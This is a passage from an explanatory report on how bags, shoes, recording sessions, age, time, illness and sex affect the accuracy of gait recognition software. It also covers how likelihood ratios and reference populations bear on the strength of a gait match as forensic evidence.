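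People carrying nothing may also score low because they were carrying something in their gallery recordings. More than 70% of GREW's sequences show someone carrying something, so a person with empty hands in the probe may well have a bag in the gallery. Researchers could test this by comparing probes whose gallery recordings show the same bag with probes whose gallery recordings don't, but Guo and colleagues do not report that comparison.

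If someone carries the same bag all evening, it can help an investigator follow that person from camera to camera. But a high gait-match score then partly reflects the bag. If a witness has already described the bag, the score adds less new evidence than it seems to.

### Shoes

Shoes offer a more direct test because Li and colleagues changed only what the systems could see. The volunteers in CCPG kept their own shoes on in all seven outfits. The researchers covered the shoes with grey in the footage and repeated the complete change-of-clothes test on four re-identification systems that use colour video. Accuracy fell by 19 to 27 points, with AP3D going from 90.1% to 68.4%. (These figures are higher than those in the earlier table because the scoring rule is different.) Hiding the face instead lowered accuracy by only one to three points.

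So these systems had been identifying people by their shoes. The grey filling removed only the colour and pattern of the shoes and left their shape and movement. A silhouette also keeps the outline of a shoe, so the silhouette results on CCPG may be somewhat too high as well. The size of that effect is unknown because Li and colleagues did not hide the shoes in the silhouettes.

There is much less evidence on how shoes affect gait. The 53 conditions in CCGR include no change of footwear. Of the 21 datasets that Zou and colleagues compare, only two older ones, USF (122 people) and TUM GAID (305 people), list shoes as a condition. Recent benchmarks therefore barely cover the case of a suspect who wore work boots at the scene and trainers at the police station.

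### Recordings from different days

Clothes, shoes, hair and lighting tend to stay the same during a single laboratory visit. In *MultiGait* (September 2026), Todt, Dissert and colleagues measured what happens when they can all change. Of the more than 20 earlier gait datasets in their comparison, only three include recordings of people from more than one session, and CASIA-B, GREW and Gait3D are not among those three.

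Researchers filmed 199 people in a laboratory at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Everyone came in November 2024, and 36 people returned once and 28 returned twice in February or March 2025. In each session, participants walked normally, quickly, with a backpack, with a crate of bottles and through a turnstile, for a total of 120 recorded walks.

Eight kinds of sensor recorded each walk from four positions:

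- a colour video camera
- a depth camera, which measures how far away each point is
- two infrared cameras, one for near-infrared light and one for body heat
- lidar, which measures distance with a laser
- radar
- two methods that detect how a body disturbs Wi-Fi signals

In the single-session test, the researchers trained each system on 80% of each person's walks from one session and tested it on the rest. For video, 18 of the 24 results (six systems in four positions) were above 98%. GaitBase scored 99.8% to 100%. GaitSet scored much lower, at 38% to 82%. Todt and colleagues suggest that this is because its designers built it to compare different camera angles, which this test did not include.

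In the cross-session test, they trained the systems on the November and March recordings and tested them on the February recordings. With video, GaitBase scored 58.6% and 59.3% from the two central positions, 73.2% from the left and 64.1% from the right. DeepGaitV2 scored between 41.1% and 48.7%, GaitGL between 48.9% and 56.3%, and GaitSet between 4.6% and 11.5%.

The next table shows the best result for each sensor across all systems and positions. A random guess among 199 people would be right about 0.5% of the time.

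| Sensor | Single session | Cross-session |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 100.0% | 73.2% |
| Depth camera | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| Near-infrared camera | 100.0% | 53.8% |
| Heat camera | 100.0% | 71.7% |
| Lidar | 100.0% | 78.4% |
| Radar | 83.4% | 9.1% |
| Wi-Fi, channel measurements | 99.6% | 2.1% |
| Wi-Fi, feedback between devices | 99.3% | 1.2% |

The gap is largest for Wi-Fi, where results are almost perfect within a single session but close to random guessing across sessions. The systems must have relied mainly on something specific to the session, whether clothing, the room or the equipment, and single-session results alone could not have revealed this.

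Depth cameras and lidar did at least as well as video, although companies and researchers often promote them as better for privacy. From the central positions, GaitBase was 13 to 18 points more accurate with a depth camera than with video. Todt and colleagues point out that current gait systems reduce every image to a silhouette, so the extra detail in colour video brings no benefit. The depth camera may also have produced cleaner silhouettes.

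It is hard to judge how much of the cross-session drop comes from clothing. To improve the quality of the data, the researchers asked participants to avoid heels and loose clothing, such as dresses and oversized garments. This excluded some of the clothes most likely to cause errors, so the drop might be larger on an ordinary street. The participants were also young (23 on average) and walked indoors under controlled lighting.

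The training may, however, have made the drop larger. Most of the 199 people came only once, so the training data showed them in a single outfit and gave the systems little chance to learn to ignore clothes. At most 64 people could appear in the February test, and many of those had only one other session for training. A system trained on people in many outfits might do better. Todt and colleagues say it is unclear whether the problem lies with current systems or the way people walk is itself too unstable.

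An investigator who compares footage of a robbery with footage taken weeks later is making a cross-session comparison, usually with worse cameras than in the tests and no control over what the suspect wears. The 59% to 73% for GaitBase is therefore more relevant than the 99.8% to 100%, though neither range gives the probability that a particular match is correct.

### What remedies recover

One way to reduce the effect of clothing is to hide the affected parts of the body. An early method starts from the gait entropy image, which is related to the energy image but highlights the moving parts, and masks the regions that move little and that clothes often alter. *Learning Effective Gait Features For Gait Recognition Using Deep Convolutional Autoencoder* reports that the mask raised accuracy with coats from 33.5% to 43.1%. Accuracy for normal walking was 100%, so most of the loss remained.

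Zou and colleagues instead gave the network more information, replacing the plain silhouette with a map in which software labels each pixel by body part, such as hair, face or left leg. With this map, DeepGaitV2 improved from 42.5% to 52.7% on CCGR. It also improved by 12 points in the easier test, so the map seems to help in general, not only when clothes change.

**Skeletons** do worse than silhouettes on CCPG, although in theory they should handle clothing changes best, because clothes don't change where the joints are. SkeletonGait drops from 61.7% when only the bag changes to 40.4% when the whole outfit does, while GaitSet, which uses silhouettes, drops from 68.5% to 60.2%. Other skeleton systems lose fewer points but start much lower. Gait-TR scores 17.5% and 15.7% respectively. One likely cause is that the software estimates the positions of the hips and knees from the surface of the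 clothes, so a different coat produces a different skeleton.

Skeletons can work better when added to silhouettes, though the benefit varies. SkeletonGait++, which uses both, scores 79.1% on CCPG after a full change of outfit, only half a point above DeepGaitV2. When Duan and colleagues added detailed posture measurements to DeepGaitV2, accuracy on SUSTech1K, an outdoor dataset, rose by 18.4 points for people in changed clothes and by 8.3 points overall. The larger gain for changed clothes suggests that posture makes up for some of what clothing hides.

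**Disentangled features** are meant to separate the person from the clothes. The network is trained to put what stays the same across a person's recordings in one part of its output and what changes in another, and the system compares only the first part. On side views in CASIA-B, one such system scored 92.3% for normal walking and 62.3% with coats. The coat score is far above the energy image's 32.7%, but still 30 points below the score for normal walking. Ye and colleagues argue that this kind of training protects only against clothing combinations that appear in the training data.

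**Clothing augmentation** adds more outfits to the training data. In *BarbieGait*, software changes people's clothes while keeping their identity the same. *BarbieGait* also presents GaitCLIF, a network designed to ignore clothing. On real recordings, GaitCLIF improved rank-1 accuracy by 1.9 points on CCPG and 2.4 points on SUSTech1K.

During training, IDWorld, by Ye and colleagues, uses an image editor to dress every person in the same plain grey outfit, turn them to the side or back, and produce a silhouette and a close-up of the head. The network learns to predict the features of these altered pictures from the original video, so it doesn't need the image editor when it searches. In a test with short clips from CCPG, this raised accuracy from 81.1% to 86.0% when people had changed their whole outfit.

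The grey outfit contributed surprisingly little. Added alone, with a fixed weight, it lowered average accuracy by 0.2 points on CCPG and raised it by 1.2 points on a version of CASIA-B. The predicted silhouette raised accuracy by 1.7 points on CCPG and 5.6 points on the CASIA-B version. When someone is wearing a thick coat, the editor has to estimate the shape of the body underneath, and a wrong estimate may be no more useful than the shape of the coat.

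Even recent systems can fail badly when people in changed clothes appear in unfamiliar footage. Gait-X, a colour system, was trained on CCPG, which has seven outfits per person. In Duan and colleagues' test on a version of CASIA-B, it scored 81.8% on normal walking and 28.5% with coats. IDWorld held up better than its rivals, but its accuracy after a full change of outfit in CCPG still fell from 92.3% when it was trained on CCPG to 39.4% when it was trained on CCGR-MINI. In the second case, it ranked the wrong person first in 61% of searches. Its lead over BiggerGait, trained on the same data each time, grew from 2.5 points to 16.2.

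## How do age and the passing of time change the result?

There is little evidence on whether gait recognition software recognises children, adults and old people equally well. On whether it still recognises the same person months later, *The Effect of Time on Gait Recognition Performance* (Matovski, Nixon and colleagues, 2012) found that accuracy fell by only about five points over nine months when people wore the same overalls each time. Nobody seems to have tested recognition on videos taken many years apart.

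### How a walk changes over a lifetime

Children change fastest. Their legs lengthen, their stride grows and their head becomes smaller relative to their body. Rescaling silhouettes to a fixed height does not remove these changes in proportion, so a boy's outline at 10 may be a poor guide to his outline at 15.

Adults change much more slowly. Xu, Makihara and colleagues say in *The OU-ISIR Gait Database comprising the Large Population Dataset with Age* (2017) that people's walks differ little between the ages of 31 and 45. Later in life, many people put on weight around the middle or begin to stoop, and both show clearly from the side. *Robust Analytics for Video-Based Gait Biometrics* (2021) lists loss of stability, momentary imbalance and a tendency to fall as signs of old age that vary in severity from person to person.

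The way old people walk can change within a year. In a group of 133 healthy people over 70, fast walking speed fell significantly between two measurements one year apart.

### Accuracy for children, adults and old people

The OU-ISIR Large Population dataset, from Osaka University, covers 4,007 people aged 1 to 94. Everyone walked under the same conditions, without the changes of clothing or baggage that make recognition harder, so results on it are close to a best case. Yagi (2021), one of its creators, reports a rank-1 accuracy of 94% in a search among 3,141 people, using an older method that describes each person by their average silhouette and how the silhouette varies over a gait cycle.

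An overall figure like this can be high even when results for one age group are poor. If a tenth of the people were over 60, and the system recognised only half of them but 99% of everyone else, the overall figure would still be 94%.

Accuracy varied with age in tests on an earlier OU-ISIR dataset of 1,035 people aged 2 to 94. The researchers attributed this to the maturity of people's walking and to their physical strength. That seems plausible, since small children are still learning to walk steadily and frail people may place their feet less consistently, which would make two recordings of the same person less alike. Guo and colleagues found consistent accuracy across age groups in GREW, the large outdoor dataset, but annotators had guessed the ages from the video.

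OULP-Age is far larger, with 63,846 people (31,093 male and 32,753 female) aged 2 to 90. Visitors to a science museum walked past a camera once, in front of a green screen, and entered their own age and sex. Annotators checked the entries twice and removed obvious mistakes, such as an adult listed as three years old. Each person has only one 2.5-second recording, so researchers can use the dataset to study age estimation but not to test whether software recognises the same person in a second recording.

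Most of this research includes few old people. The Large Population dataset has few people over 50, and Xu and colleagues say that even OULP-Age needs more elderly people.

### Estimating age from a walk

Software can also estimate a walker's age, which might help investigators who have no suspect. Xu and colleagues tested systems that use gait energy images (averaged silhouettes). They trained each system on the images and ages of half the people in OULP-Age, then tested it on the other half. The most accurate method finds the 1,000 training images most similar to the new one and predicts an age from the ages of those people, giving more weight to closer matches. Newer methods often make a series of yes-or-no predictions instead, such as whether the person is over 20 and whether they are over 21.

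Researchers usually report the mean absolute error, which is the average number of years by which the age estimates are wrong in either direction. If a system estimates that people aged 20, 40 and 70 are 26, 43 and 58, the errors are 6, 3 and 12 years, so the mean absolute error is 7 years. *Robust Analytics for Video-Based Gait Biometrics* reports a mean absolute error of 8.2 years in a test on 1,728 people aged 2 to 94.

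In Xu and colleagues' test, the best method estimated age from gait to within 10 years for 74.2% of people and within 15 years for 88.5%. The estimate was off by more than 15 years for about one person in nine. Police could not use an estimate of 35 to rule out a suspect aged 22 or 50.

Most of the methods tend to overestimate the age of people under 20 and underestimate the age of people over 50, especially women. They underestimate the age of old people who are slim and upright. Long coats, long dresses and unusual habits, such as swinging the arms very high, also cause large errors. The methods also gave some people negative ages.

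The training data affect which sex gets more accurate estimates. When Xu and colleagues trained a system on equal numbers of males and females in each age group up to 50, its errors were smaller for females. When they used a training set of the same size that followed the natural mix of museum visitors, its errors were smaller for males. They suspect that women's clothes and hairstyles vary more, which makes the composition of the training data more important.

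Children's ages are the easiest to estimate, provided the person is already known to be a child. A system trained and tested only on children under 15 had a mean error of about one year. Restricting the age range also cut the error for people aged 31 to 45 by more than half. But much of that gain may come from the restriction itself, because always guessing the middle of a 15-year range would give an average error of less than four years.

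This explains a poor result in MultiGait, the dataset with several recording sessions. Todt and colleagues divided their participants into five age groups of roughly equal size and trained systems to predict each person's group. Accuracy rarely rose above 20%, the level of random guessing. All the participants were between 18 and 34, so an error of eight years would cover half the range. The result shows only that these systems could not tell apart young adults whose ages differ by a few years, not that gait lacks information about age.

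### Recognising the same person months later

Early studies made time look like the most serious problem in gait recognition. Matovski and colleagues collected their results.

| Test | Gap between recordings | Accuracy after the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gait Challenge dataset | 6 months | 3% (78% before) |
| Gait Challenge, another method | 6 months | 10% |
| 10 people, searched for among 115 | 6 months | 37% |
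| UMD dataset, 25 people | 3 months | 30% |
| MIT dataset, 24 people | 2 months | 30% to 60% |

None of these studies controlled clothing. People's shoes also changed in the Gait Challenge dataset, and the camera angle changed in UMD. The falls in accuracy could therefore have had little to do with time.

To separate the effect of time from that of clothing, Matovski and colleagues recorded 25 people aged 20 to 52 in an indoor tunnel with 12 cameras. The volunteers wore white overalls over their normal clothes at the start and again one, four and nine months later. The lighting, floor and camera positions stayed the same. The researchers also recorded the volunteers in their normal clothes at nine months and in two more of their own outfits at twelve months.

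The software compared gait energy images from the side, front and top. When people wore overalls in both recordings, it identified the right person in 95% of cases after nine months. When they wore overalls in one recording and normal clothes in the other, accuracy fell from 100% to 30%, even though the recordings were only minutes apart. Changing from one ordinary outfit to another reduced accuracy less. So changes of clothing probably caused most of the decline that earlier researchers had blamed on time.

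The timing of the small remaining loss also suggests that ageing did not cause it. Scores for the same person and scores for different people overlapped more after one month than on the same day, but the overlap barely changed between one month and nine months, when ageing should have made it grow. Matovski and colleagues suspect the clothes worn under the overalls, since results were best when they compared sessions from seasons with similar temperatures.

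This is the best available test of time alone, but it was easy. The software had to choose among at most 25 people, and police cameras rarely film from above. The researchers also reported the highest accuracy from several ways of splitting the data, although the results varied little between splits.

However, the energy images kept each person's height and build, which change little in nine months. The researchers also tried the gait entropy image, which does not keep height. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. For recordings one month apart, it was 6.4% for the three combined energy images and 14.6% for the entropy image. Using three views instead of one may explain part of that difference, but build probably helped too. The 95% therefore shows that a person in the same clothes stays recognisable,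 but not that the walk itself stays the same.

Schöllhorn, Horst and Mildner studied movement without the body's outline in *One-year persistence of individual gait patterns identified in a follow-up study* (2017). They had 46 people walk barefoot across plates that measure how the foot pushes against the ground, on two dates 7 to 16 months apart. Software assigned 914 of 920 walks (99.4%) to the right person. But 920 walks is 20 per person, which suggests that they pooled the 10 walks from each date. If so, the software had probably trained on walks from both dates, whereas police would usually need to match recordings from different dates.

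A person's walk also differs a little from one session to the next. *Intra-individual gait patterns across different time-scales* reports that software could tell one person's sessions apart by how their joint angles changed during a stride. Median accuracy ranged from 82.8% to 100% over four time intervals, although basic measurements such as speed and step length did not differ significantly. So a walk can be distinctive enough to identify someone among a few dozen people and still change measurably between sessions.

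Training software on recordings from several dates may help it learn which features of a person's gait last. *Digital wearable insole-based identification of knee arthropathies and gait signatures* compares this to face recognition, where software has to see people with and without hats to learn that a hat is not part of the face. Few gait datasets allow such training, and in those with several sessions, more than the date usually changes. In *GaitFace* (2026), the camera angle and the scene change between the two sessions, and some people change clothes. Clothes could also change between sessions in MultiGait, where ageing is unlikely to explain the large drop in accuracy over a few months.

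### Injury, illness, pregnancy and weight

A person's gait can also change suddenly. Van Mastrigt and colleagues list injuries, surgery, physical and mental disorders, medication, pregnancy and changes in body weight as things that may affect it. Their list does not include estimates of how much each one would lower a match score.

Researchers have followed gait changes in Parkinson's disease for longer than those from most other causes. Babcock, Stephen and Vanderhorst (2025), in *A personalized gait signature assay in Parkinson's disease*, measured patients' steps on a walkway at five speeds. Their "gait signature" is the relation between walking speed and a measurement such as stride length. The results were stable when patients repeated the test within 60 days. In every patient who returned six or seven years after the first visit, at least one measurement had shifted, most often swing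 time (the time a foot spends in the air), followed by stride length. Some patients had been stable for years before the change began, so a walk that stays the same for one year may still change within seven.

Other illnesses may not change a person's average gait much for a while. In people with multiple sclerosis, average gait measurements taken a year apart agreed closely, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement). Measurements of how much their steps varied agreed less well.

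Weight gain and pregnancy widen a person's outline and can also change posture and movement. Matovski and colleagues expect weight change to remain a problem for silhouette-based methods even if researchers solve the clothing problem.

None of these studies measures how often gait software fails after an injury, a pregnancy or a large change in weight. The recognition tests tend to leave such cases out. Nobody in Matovski and colleagues' study reported a major injury, and Todt and colleagues accepted only people who could walk without aid. Their results therefore apply mainly to healthy people whose bodies have not changed much.

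### When the recordings are years apart

The longest time span in Xu and colleagues' 2017 overview of gait datasets is one year, in the dataset from Matovski and colleagues. Newer datasets often cover much less time. *Walking Further* (2026), for example, presents recordings of 101 people over four weeks. No one appears to have tested how well gait software recognises people from videos taken five or ten years apart, whether they were children, middle-aged or old at the start.

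The nine-month result cannot fill this gap. It comes from healthy adults, and a flat trend over nine months is weak evidence of what happens when someone grows up, becomes ill or reaches old age. The hardest case may be a suspect who was a young teenager at the time of the crime. Children's bodies change so quickly that software can estimate a child's age to within about a year, and the same changes should make an old recording a poor match for the adult.

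Suppose the police reopen the case of the man outside the shop after 15 years and record Ben and David again. Ben, who was the man in the original footage, has gained weight and has a stiff knee. If he scores low against that footage, the score would be weak evidence that he was somewhere else, because the changes in his body could explain it. David, who is 15 years younger than Ben, could score high partly because he is now the age that Ben was then.

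It would be better to compare the original footage with a video of each man from about the same time, such as a family film or an old security recording. Van Mastrigt and colleagues recommend comparing walks recorded under similar circumstances, and a similar date would remove most of the effect of ageing. If no such video exists, an expert cannot give the court a measured error rate for a 15-year gap.

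## How does sex change the result?

Software can usually tell men from women in video of people walking, and was right more than 90% of the time in recent laboratory tests. Because a person's sex rarely changes between recordings, the main danger is a false match. The software probably rates two strangers of the same sex as more alike than two strangers picked at random. In GREW, the large outdoor dataset, systems recognised women more accurately than men, but clothes and hairstyles may explain much of that difference.

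### How men's and women's walks differ

Besides the average differences in speed and stride, many studies describe a sideways tilt of the pelvis as characteristic of women's gait, according to *A Framework For Gait-Based User Demography Estimation Using Inertial Sensors* (2024).

Men also tend to have broader shoulders relative to their hips. Hanisch and colleagues describe a related measure, the centre of moment, which the psychologists Kozlowski and Cutting found important when people judge a walker's sex. It comes from how the shoulders and hips move relative to each other, but it also depends on their widths. In a simple version, it is the point where lines drawn from each shoulder to the opposite hip cross. If the shoulders are 40 cm wide and the hips 30 cm, the lines cross 57% of the way down the trunk, compared with 51% if the widths are 36 cm and 34 cm.

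Men and women overlap heavily on any single measurement. Many women, for example, walk faster than many men. Suppose that walking speeds in both groups follow a bell curve and that men's average speed is half a standard deviation above women's (the standard deviation measures how much people within each group vary). The two curves would then share 80% of their area, and a guess at someone's sex from speed alone would be right only 60% of the time.

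Many weak clues can add up, though. With 36 independent measurements that each differed by this much, the best guess of a walker's sex would be right 93% of the time. Real measurements are not independent, since tall people tend to have long strides, so each extra one adds less information. People seem to make only limited use of these clues. *Real-time and robust multiple-view gender classification using gait features in video surveillance* (Do, Nguyen and Kim, 2019) reports that human observers were right 63% of the time in an early experiment that showed them only points of light on walkers' bodies.

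Researchers disagree about whether build or movement reveals more about a walker's sex. Hanisch and colleagues also trained their classifier to predict sex from the same motion-capture recordings of 29 women and 28 men, this time with different people in the training and test data. The classifier was about as accurate with a single pose as with a whole stride, but less accurate when they removed body proportions and kept the movement. *Person Identification from Contextual Motion* (2026) cites Troje's earlier, opposite finding that movement reveals a walker's gender better than the structure of the skeleton does.

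Height may explain part of the disagreement. The poses in Hanisch and colleagues' test kept each person's real height, which is a strong clue to sex. Silhouette systems rescale everyone to the same height, so they could rely more on movement.

### How well software predicts the gender label

Researchers build a gender classifier by training software on recordings with a gender label, usually "male" or "female", and then testing it on other people.

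Todt and colleagues used gait to classify the 199 adults in MultiGait as men or women. With ordinary video and the GaitBase model, their balanced accuracy was 91.9% to 97.5%, depending on the camera's position. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for men and women, so random guessing scores 50% even when one group is larger. The best results with depth cameras and lidar were 99.7%.

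Height explains little of this. When the same system sorted people into five height groups from video, it was right only 25% to 37% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Dresses and heels are also unlikely to explain it, since the researchers had asked participants to avoid them, but hairstyles and other clothes could.

Software can also recognise a walker's sex from a skeleton, which is a set of joint positions estimated from video. Catruna, Cosma and Radoi (2021) did this in *From Face to Gait*, using videos of 226 people walking towards the camera. Their F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 92%. Across all the camera angles in the CASIA-B dataset, it was 89%. They scaled each skeleton by its shoulder width and trunk length to remove information about appearance. But this preserves the ratio of hip width to shoulder width, so their system may still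 have been using build.

Do and colleagues also used CASIA-B. They trained a gender classifier on 30 women and 30 men, tested it on one more of each, and repeated this until they had tested all 62 people. It was right for 98.8% of normal walks, 92.5% of walks with a bag and 92.7% of walks in a coat. When software first trimmed the bulges of bags and coats from the outline, accuracy rose to 94.4% with a bag and 93.5% in a coat. They noticed that the outline of the head and hair contains information about gender from both the front and the side.

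An investigator could use a prediction of someone's sex to shorten a search, as Ng, Tay and Goi (2012) suggest in *Vision-based Human Gender Recognition* for searches of photographs. But a wrong prediction could exclude the right person before the police compare any gait signatures. In Do and colleagues' test, the classifier was wrong for 6.5% of people in coats. If the police searched only people with the predicted label, that error rate would exclude the right person from 6.5% of searches for someone in a coat.

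### Why women were easier to recognise in GREW

Guo and colleagues also broke down rank-1 accuracy on GREW by gender label and age. Both SPOSGait and the older GaitSet recognised women more accurately than men in most age groups. SPOSGait's accuracy varied little with age, but GaitSet was less accurate for children, and slightly less accurate for old people, than for other adults. The researchers show these results in charts and do not discuss the size of the gap between the sexes. GREW has similar numbers of women and men, so a shortage of men in the data does not explain the gap.

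Guo and colleagues suggest that women's clothing and hairstyles vary more, which may make their silhouettes easier to tell apart. Suppose Ana has a bun and a long skirt, Carla has short hair and wide trousers, and Ben and David both have short hair and jeans. The women's outlines would differ more than the men's, even if all four had equally distinctive walks. Part of the apparent effect of sex would then be an effect of clothing.

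This advantage would also last only until people changed clothes, which few had reason to do during GREW's single day of filming. If Ana wore a skirt and a bun in the first recording, then jeans and loose hair a week later, the change would make her harder to recognise. Systems might even recognise women less accurately than men when the recordings come from different days.

GREW's clothing results do not settle the question. SPOSGait was more accurate than average for people in skirts, but GaitSet was less accurate (44.3%, against 46.3% overall) and still recognised women better than men. Skirts alone therefore can't explain the women's advantage, although a wider variety of outfits and hairstyles might. (Bags show a similar reversal. They went with higher accuracy for SPOSGait and lower accuracy for GaitSet, so the benefit of carrying the same bag all day may depend on the system.)

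A better test would compare men and women in identical overalls, or in different clothes on different days. Nobody seems to have published such a test for gait. Results from face recognition can't replace it, because the difference between the sexes can be reversed there. *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020), a survey, lists a study in which face recognition performed worse on women.

### Why strangers of the same sex may match more often

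Rank-1 accuracy does not measure how often a system declares a match between strangers, which is what matters for an innocent suspect. If some of the numbers in a gait signature vary with hip width, stride or hair, two women will tend to have similar values for them, and the system can use only the remaining numbers to tell the women apart. If they are also of similar age and build, even fewer numbers will differ between them.

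This makes an average false match rate misleading. Let *p* be the share of all pairs of strangers who belong to the same group, *s* the false match rate for those pairs, and *d* the rate for all other pairs. Then:

average false match rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Suppose a test includes two sexes, four age groups and three builds, with equal numbers of people in each of the 24 combinations. The false match rates below are invented.

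| Pair of strangers | Share of all pairs | False match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same sex, age group and build | 1 in 24 | 10% |
| All other pairs | 23 in 24 | 0.6% |
| All pairs together | 24 in 24 | 1.0% |

A developer who tested random pairs would report a false match rate of 1%. But for an innocent suspect who shares the culprit's sex, age and build, the rate is 10%. If the police compared the probe with 20 such people, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 88%. At the average rate, it would be 18%. (The choice of people for this comparison also affects how much a match is worth as evidence.)

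The formula limits how much sex alone can raise the false match rate. With equal numbers of men and women, about half of all pairs of strangers are the same sex. If the average false match rate is 1%, the rate for same-sex pairs can be at most 2%, even if the system never matches a man with a woman. The rate can rise much more in narrower groups, up to 24 times the average in this example.

The size of the increase for gait video is unknown. In *Security Analysis of Impostor Attempts with Respect to Gender in Gait Biometrics*, Gafurov (2007) set out to compare scores for strangers of the same gender with scores for strangers of different genders, but used a motion sensor worn on the body rather than video. In one example of the problem from GREW, GaitSet ranked the wrong person first in a search, which Guo and colleagues attributed to the similar skirts the two people wore.

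Body-worn sensors also provide indirect evidence. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the gender label from gait signatures produced by five systems that had been trained only to identify people. On a dataset of 320 men and 320 women, the best classifier for each system was right 62% to 70% of the time, so the signatures contained information about gender.

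Information about sex may not be necessary for identification. On a smaller dataset of 53 people, one system's gender predictions were right 51% of the time, close to random guessing, yet its equal error rate for identity was only 5.4%. Khan and colleagues' results also don't show how much closer together two women's signatures are than a woman's and a man's, because a classifier can use a small difference that hardly changes the overall distance.

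The evidence from face recognition is more direct. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) reports that false matches can be significantly more likely between people in the same demographic group, so the number of false matches depends on who is in the gallery. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) notes that shared gender and race alone typically do not raise the false match rate to an unacceptable level. But a small rise in the rate for single comparisons can cause many more false matches in a large gallery, and the paper describes this as a legitimate concern when police search galleries of similar people.

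Gait systems probably behave the same way as face recognition systems, since they also compare lists of numbers that partly reflect sex. But this is an inference, and the effect may differ in size. A silhouette contains less detail about an individual than a clear picture of a face, so traits shared by a whole group could make up more of the match score.

### What the gender label records

Participants in MultiGait reported their own gender, while annotators labelled the people in GREW from video. Catruna and colleagues also trained a system on labels from face-analysis software, which made mistakes when people wore hats or the image was blurry.

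Annotators' guesses about sex could distort the GREW results. Ng and colleagues note that people use hair and clothes to judge gender, so annotators may have labelled some women with short hair and trousers as men. Long hair and skirts would then be more common in the group labelled female than among women in general. If people with long hair or skirts are easier to recognise, the labelling would account for some of the gap between the sexes.

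Sex labels can differ between studies even for a small laboratory dataset. Martín-Félez, Mollineda and Sánchez, in *A Gender Recognition Experiment on the CASIA Gait Database*, count 31 women and 93 men in CASIA-B. Do and colleagues give the same count. Catruna and colleagues labelled the same 124 people by hand and counted 32 women and 92 men. One wrong label among the 62 people in Do and colleagues' test could change the accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, more than the classifier's error rate of 1.2% on normal walks.

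Self-reported labels avoid this guesswork, but they do not always describe a person's body. Todt and colleagues point out that their participants reported their gender identity, while the features the system learned probably reflect biological sex, "which can inherently result in misclassification". If a transgender woman gives her gender as female and the system outputs "male", the result counts as an error, even if the system measured her body correctly.

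Non-binary people are usually missing from these tests. Ng and colleagues define gender recognition as a choice between male and female, so such a classifier cannot correctly classify someone who is neither. Todt and colleagues left out anyone who gave a custom answer or none. Three of their participants, about 1.5%, were in the category "other or n/a".

A gender transition could also affect whether a system recognises someone. Between two recordings, the person may change their hair and clothes, and hormone treatment can change their body shape. These changes would make the two silhouettes less alike, as a large change in weight would. Nobody seems to have measured how often gait systems fail to recognise people after a transition, and datasets that record only "male" or "female" do not show which participants have transitioned.

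## How strong is a gait match as evidence?

A gait match is usually weak evidence that two recordings show the same person. Its strength depends on how often two strangers would match equally well, and few reliable figures exist for surveillance video. Forensic scientists express this strength as a likelihood ratio, but even a high ratio can leave a suspect far more likely to be innocent than guilty if the police have little other evidence.

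### What a likelihood ratio measures

A likelihood ratio compares how well two explanations account for the same evidence. For gait, the two explanations are that the recordings show the same person and that they show different people.

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if they show one person ÷ probability of the evidence if they show two people

Suppose the man filmed outside the shop turned his right foot inward. If a suspect does so in 80% of his recordings, and 5% of other people do, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16. A ratio of 1 would not help to decide whether the suspect is the man filmed, and a ratio below 1 would be evidence that he is not.

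*Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (Vergeer, 2026) describes the top of this fraction as similarity and the bottom as typicality. Even a close match between two walks is weak evidence if most people walk that way.

Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, adds that the likelihood ratio should be right for the case at hand, not just on average. A ratio of 1,000 should mean that this result is 1,000 times more probable if the images show the same person than if they show two different people.

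### From a likelihood ratio to a probability

A likelihood ratio is not the probability that the suspect is the man in the footage. To get that probability, a court also needs to know how likely he was to be the man before it heard the gait evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

According to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025), the expert supplies the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury supplies the odds before that evidence is considered.

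Suppose 10,000 people could have been the culprit outside the shop and no other evidence points to any of them. The odds that a given suspect is the culprit are 1 to 9,999. A gait match with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises the odds to 100 to 9,999, a probability of 100 ÷ 10,099, or about 1%. If the culprit always matches, a ratio of 100 means that one innocent person in 100 matches too. About 100 innocent people would then match, so the suspect is one of roughly 101 people who do.

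The same match is much stronger when other evidence has already narrowed the list. The table assumes that everyone on the list is equally likely to be the man before the gait evidence is considered.

| People who could be the man | Likelihood ratio 5 | Likelihood ratio 20 | Likelihood ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 100 | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 83% | 96% |

The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability of the evidence with the probability of guilt. In the example with 10,000 people, a prosecutor might argue that only 1% of innocent people would match, so there is only a 1% chance that the suspect is innocent. The real chance that he is not the man is about 99%. This mistake is especially tempting when the police found the suspect by searching a large gallery for similar walks, because they may then have no other evidence against him. (And a man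 who did walk past the shop may still have committed no crime.)

### Which strangers to compare the suspect with

To estimate how often strangers would match, an expert must choose a reference population, and this choice can make the likelihood ratio several times larger or smaller. Suppose 5% of all people but 20% of men over 70 have a stooped, shuffling walk, and that anyone who has this walk always walks that way. If the suspect is a man over 70, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 when the expert compares him with everyone, but 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 when the expert compares him with other men over 70.

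The right choice depends on what the court already knows. Suppose the 10,000 possible culprits include 1,000 men over 70, and the footage clearly shows a man of about that age. Of those men, 200 have the shuffling walk. The suspect is one of these 200, so the probability that he is the man in the footage is 0.5%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the court starts from the 1,000 older men and uses the ratio of 5.

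If the court starts from the 1,000 older men but uses the ratio of 20, it gets 2%, which is four times too high. It has counted the man's age and sex twice, once to shorten the list and again to make his walk seem unusual. The ratio of 20 would be correct only if nobody could tell the walker's age or sex from the footage or from other evidence.

The same reasoning applies to clothing and build. If the police chose their suspects because a witness described a heavy man in a long coat, the relevant strangers are other heavy men in long coats.

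### How common are particular ways of walking?

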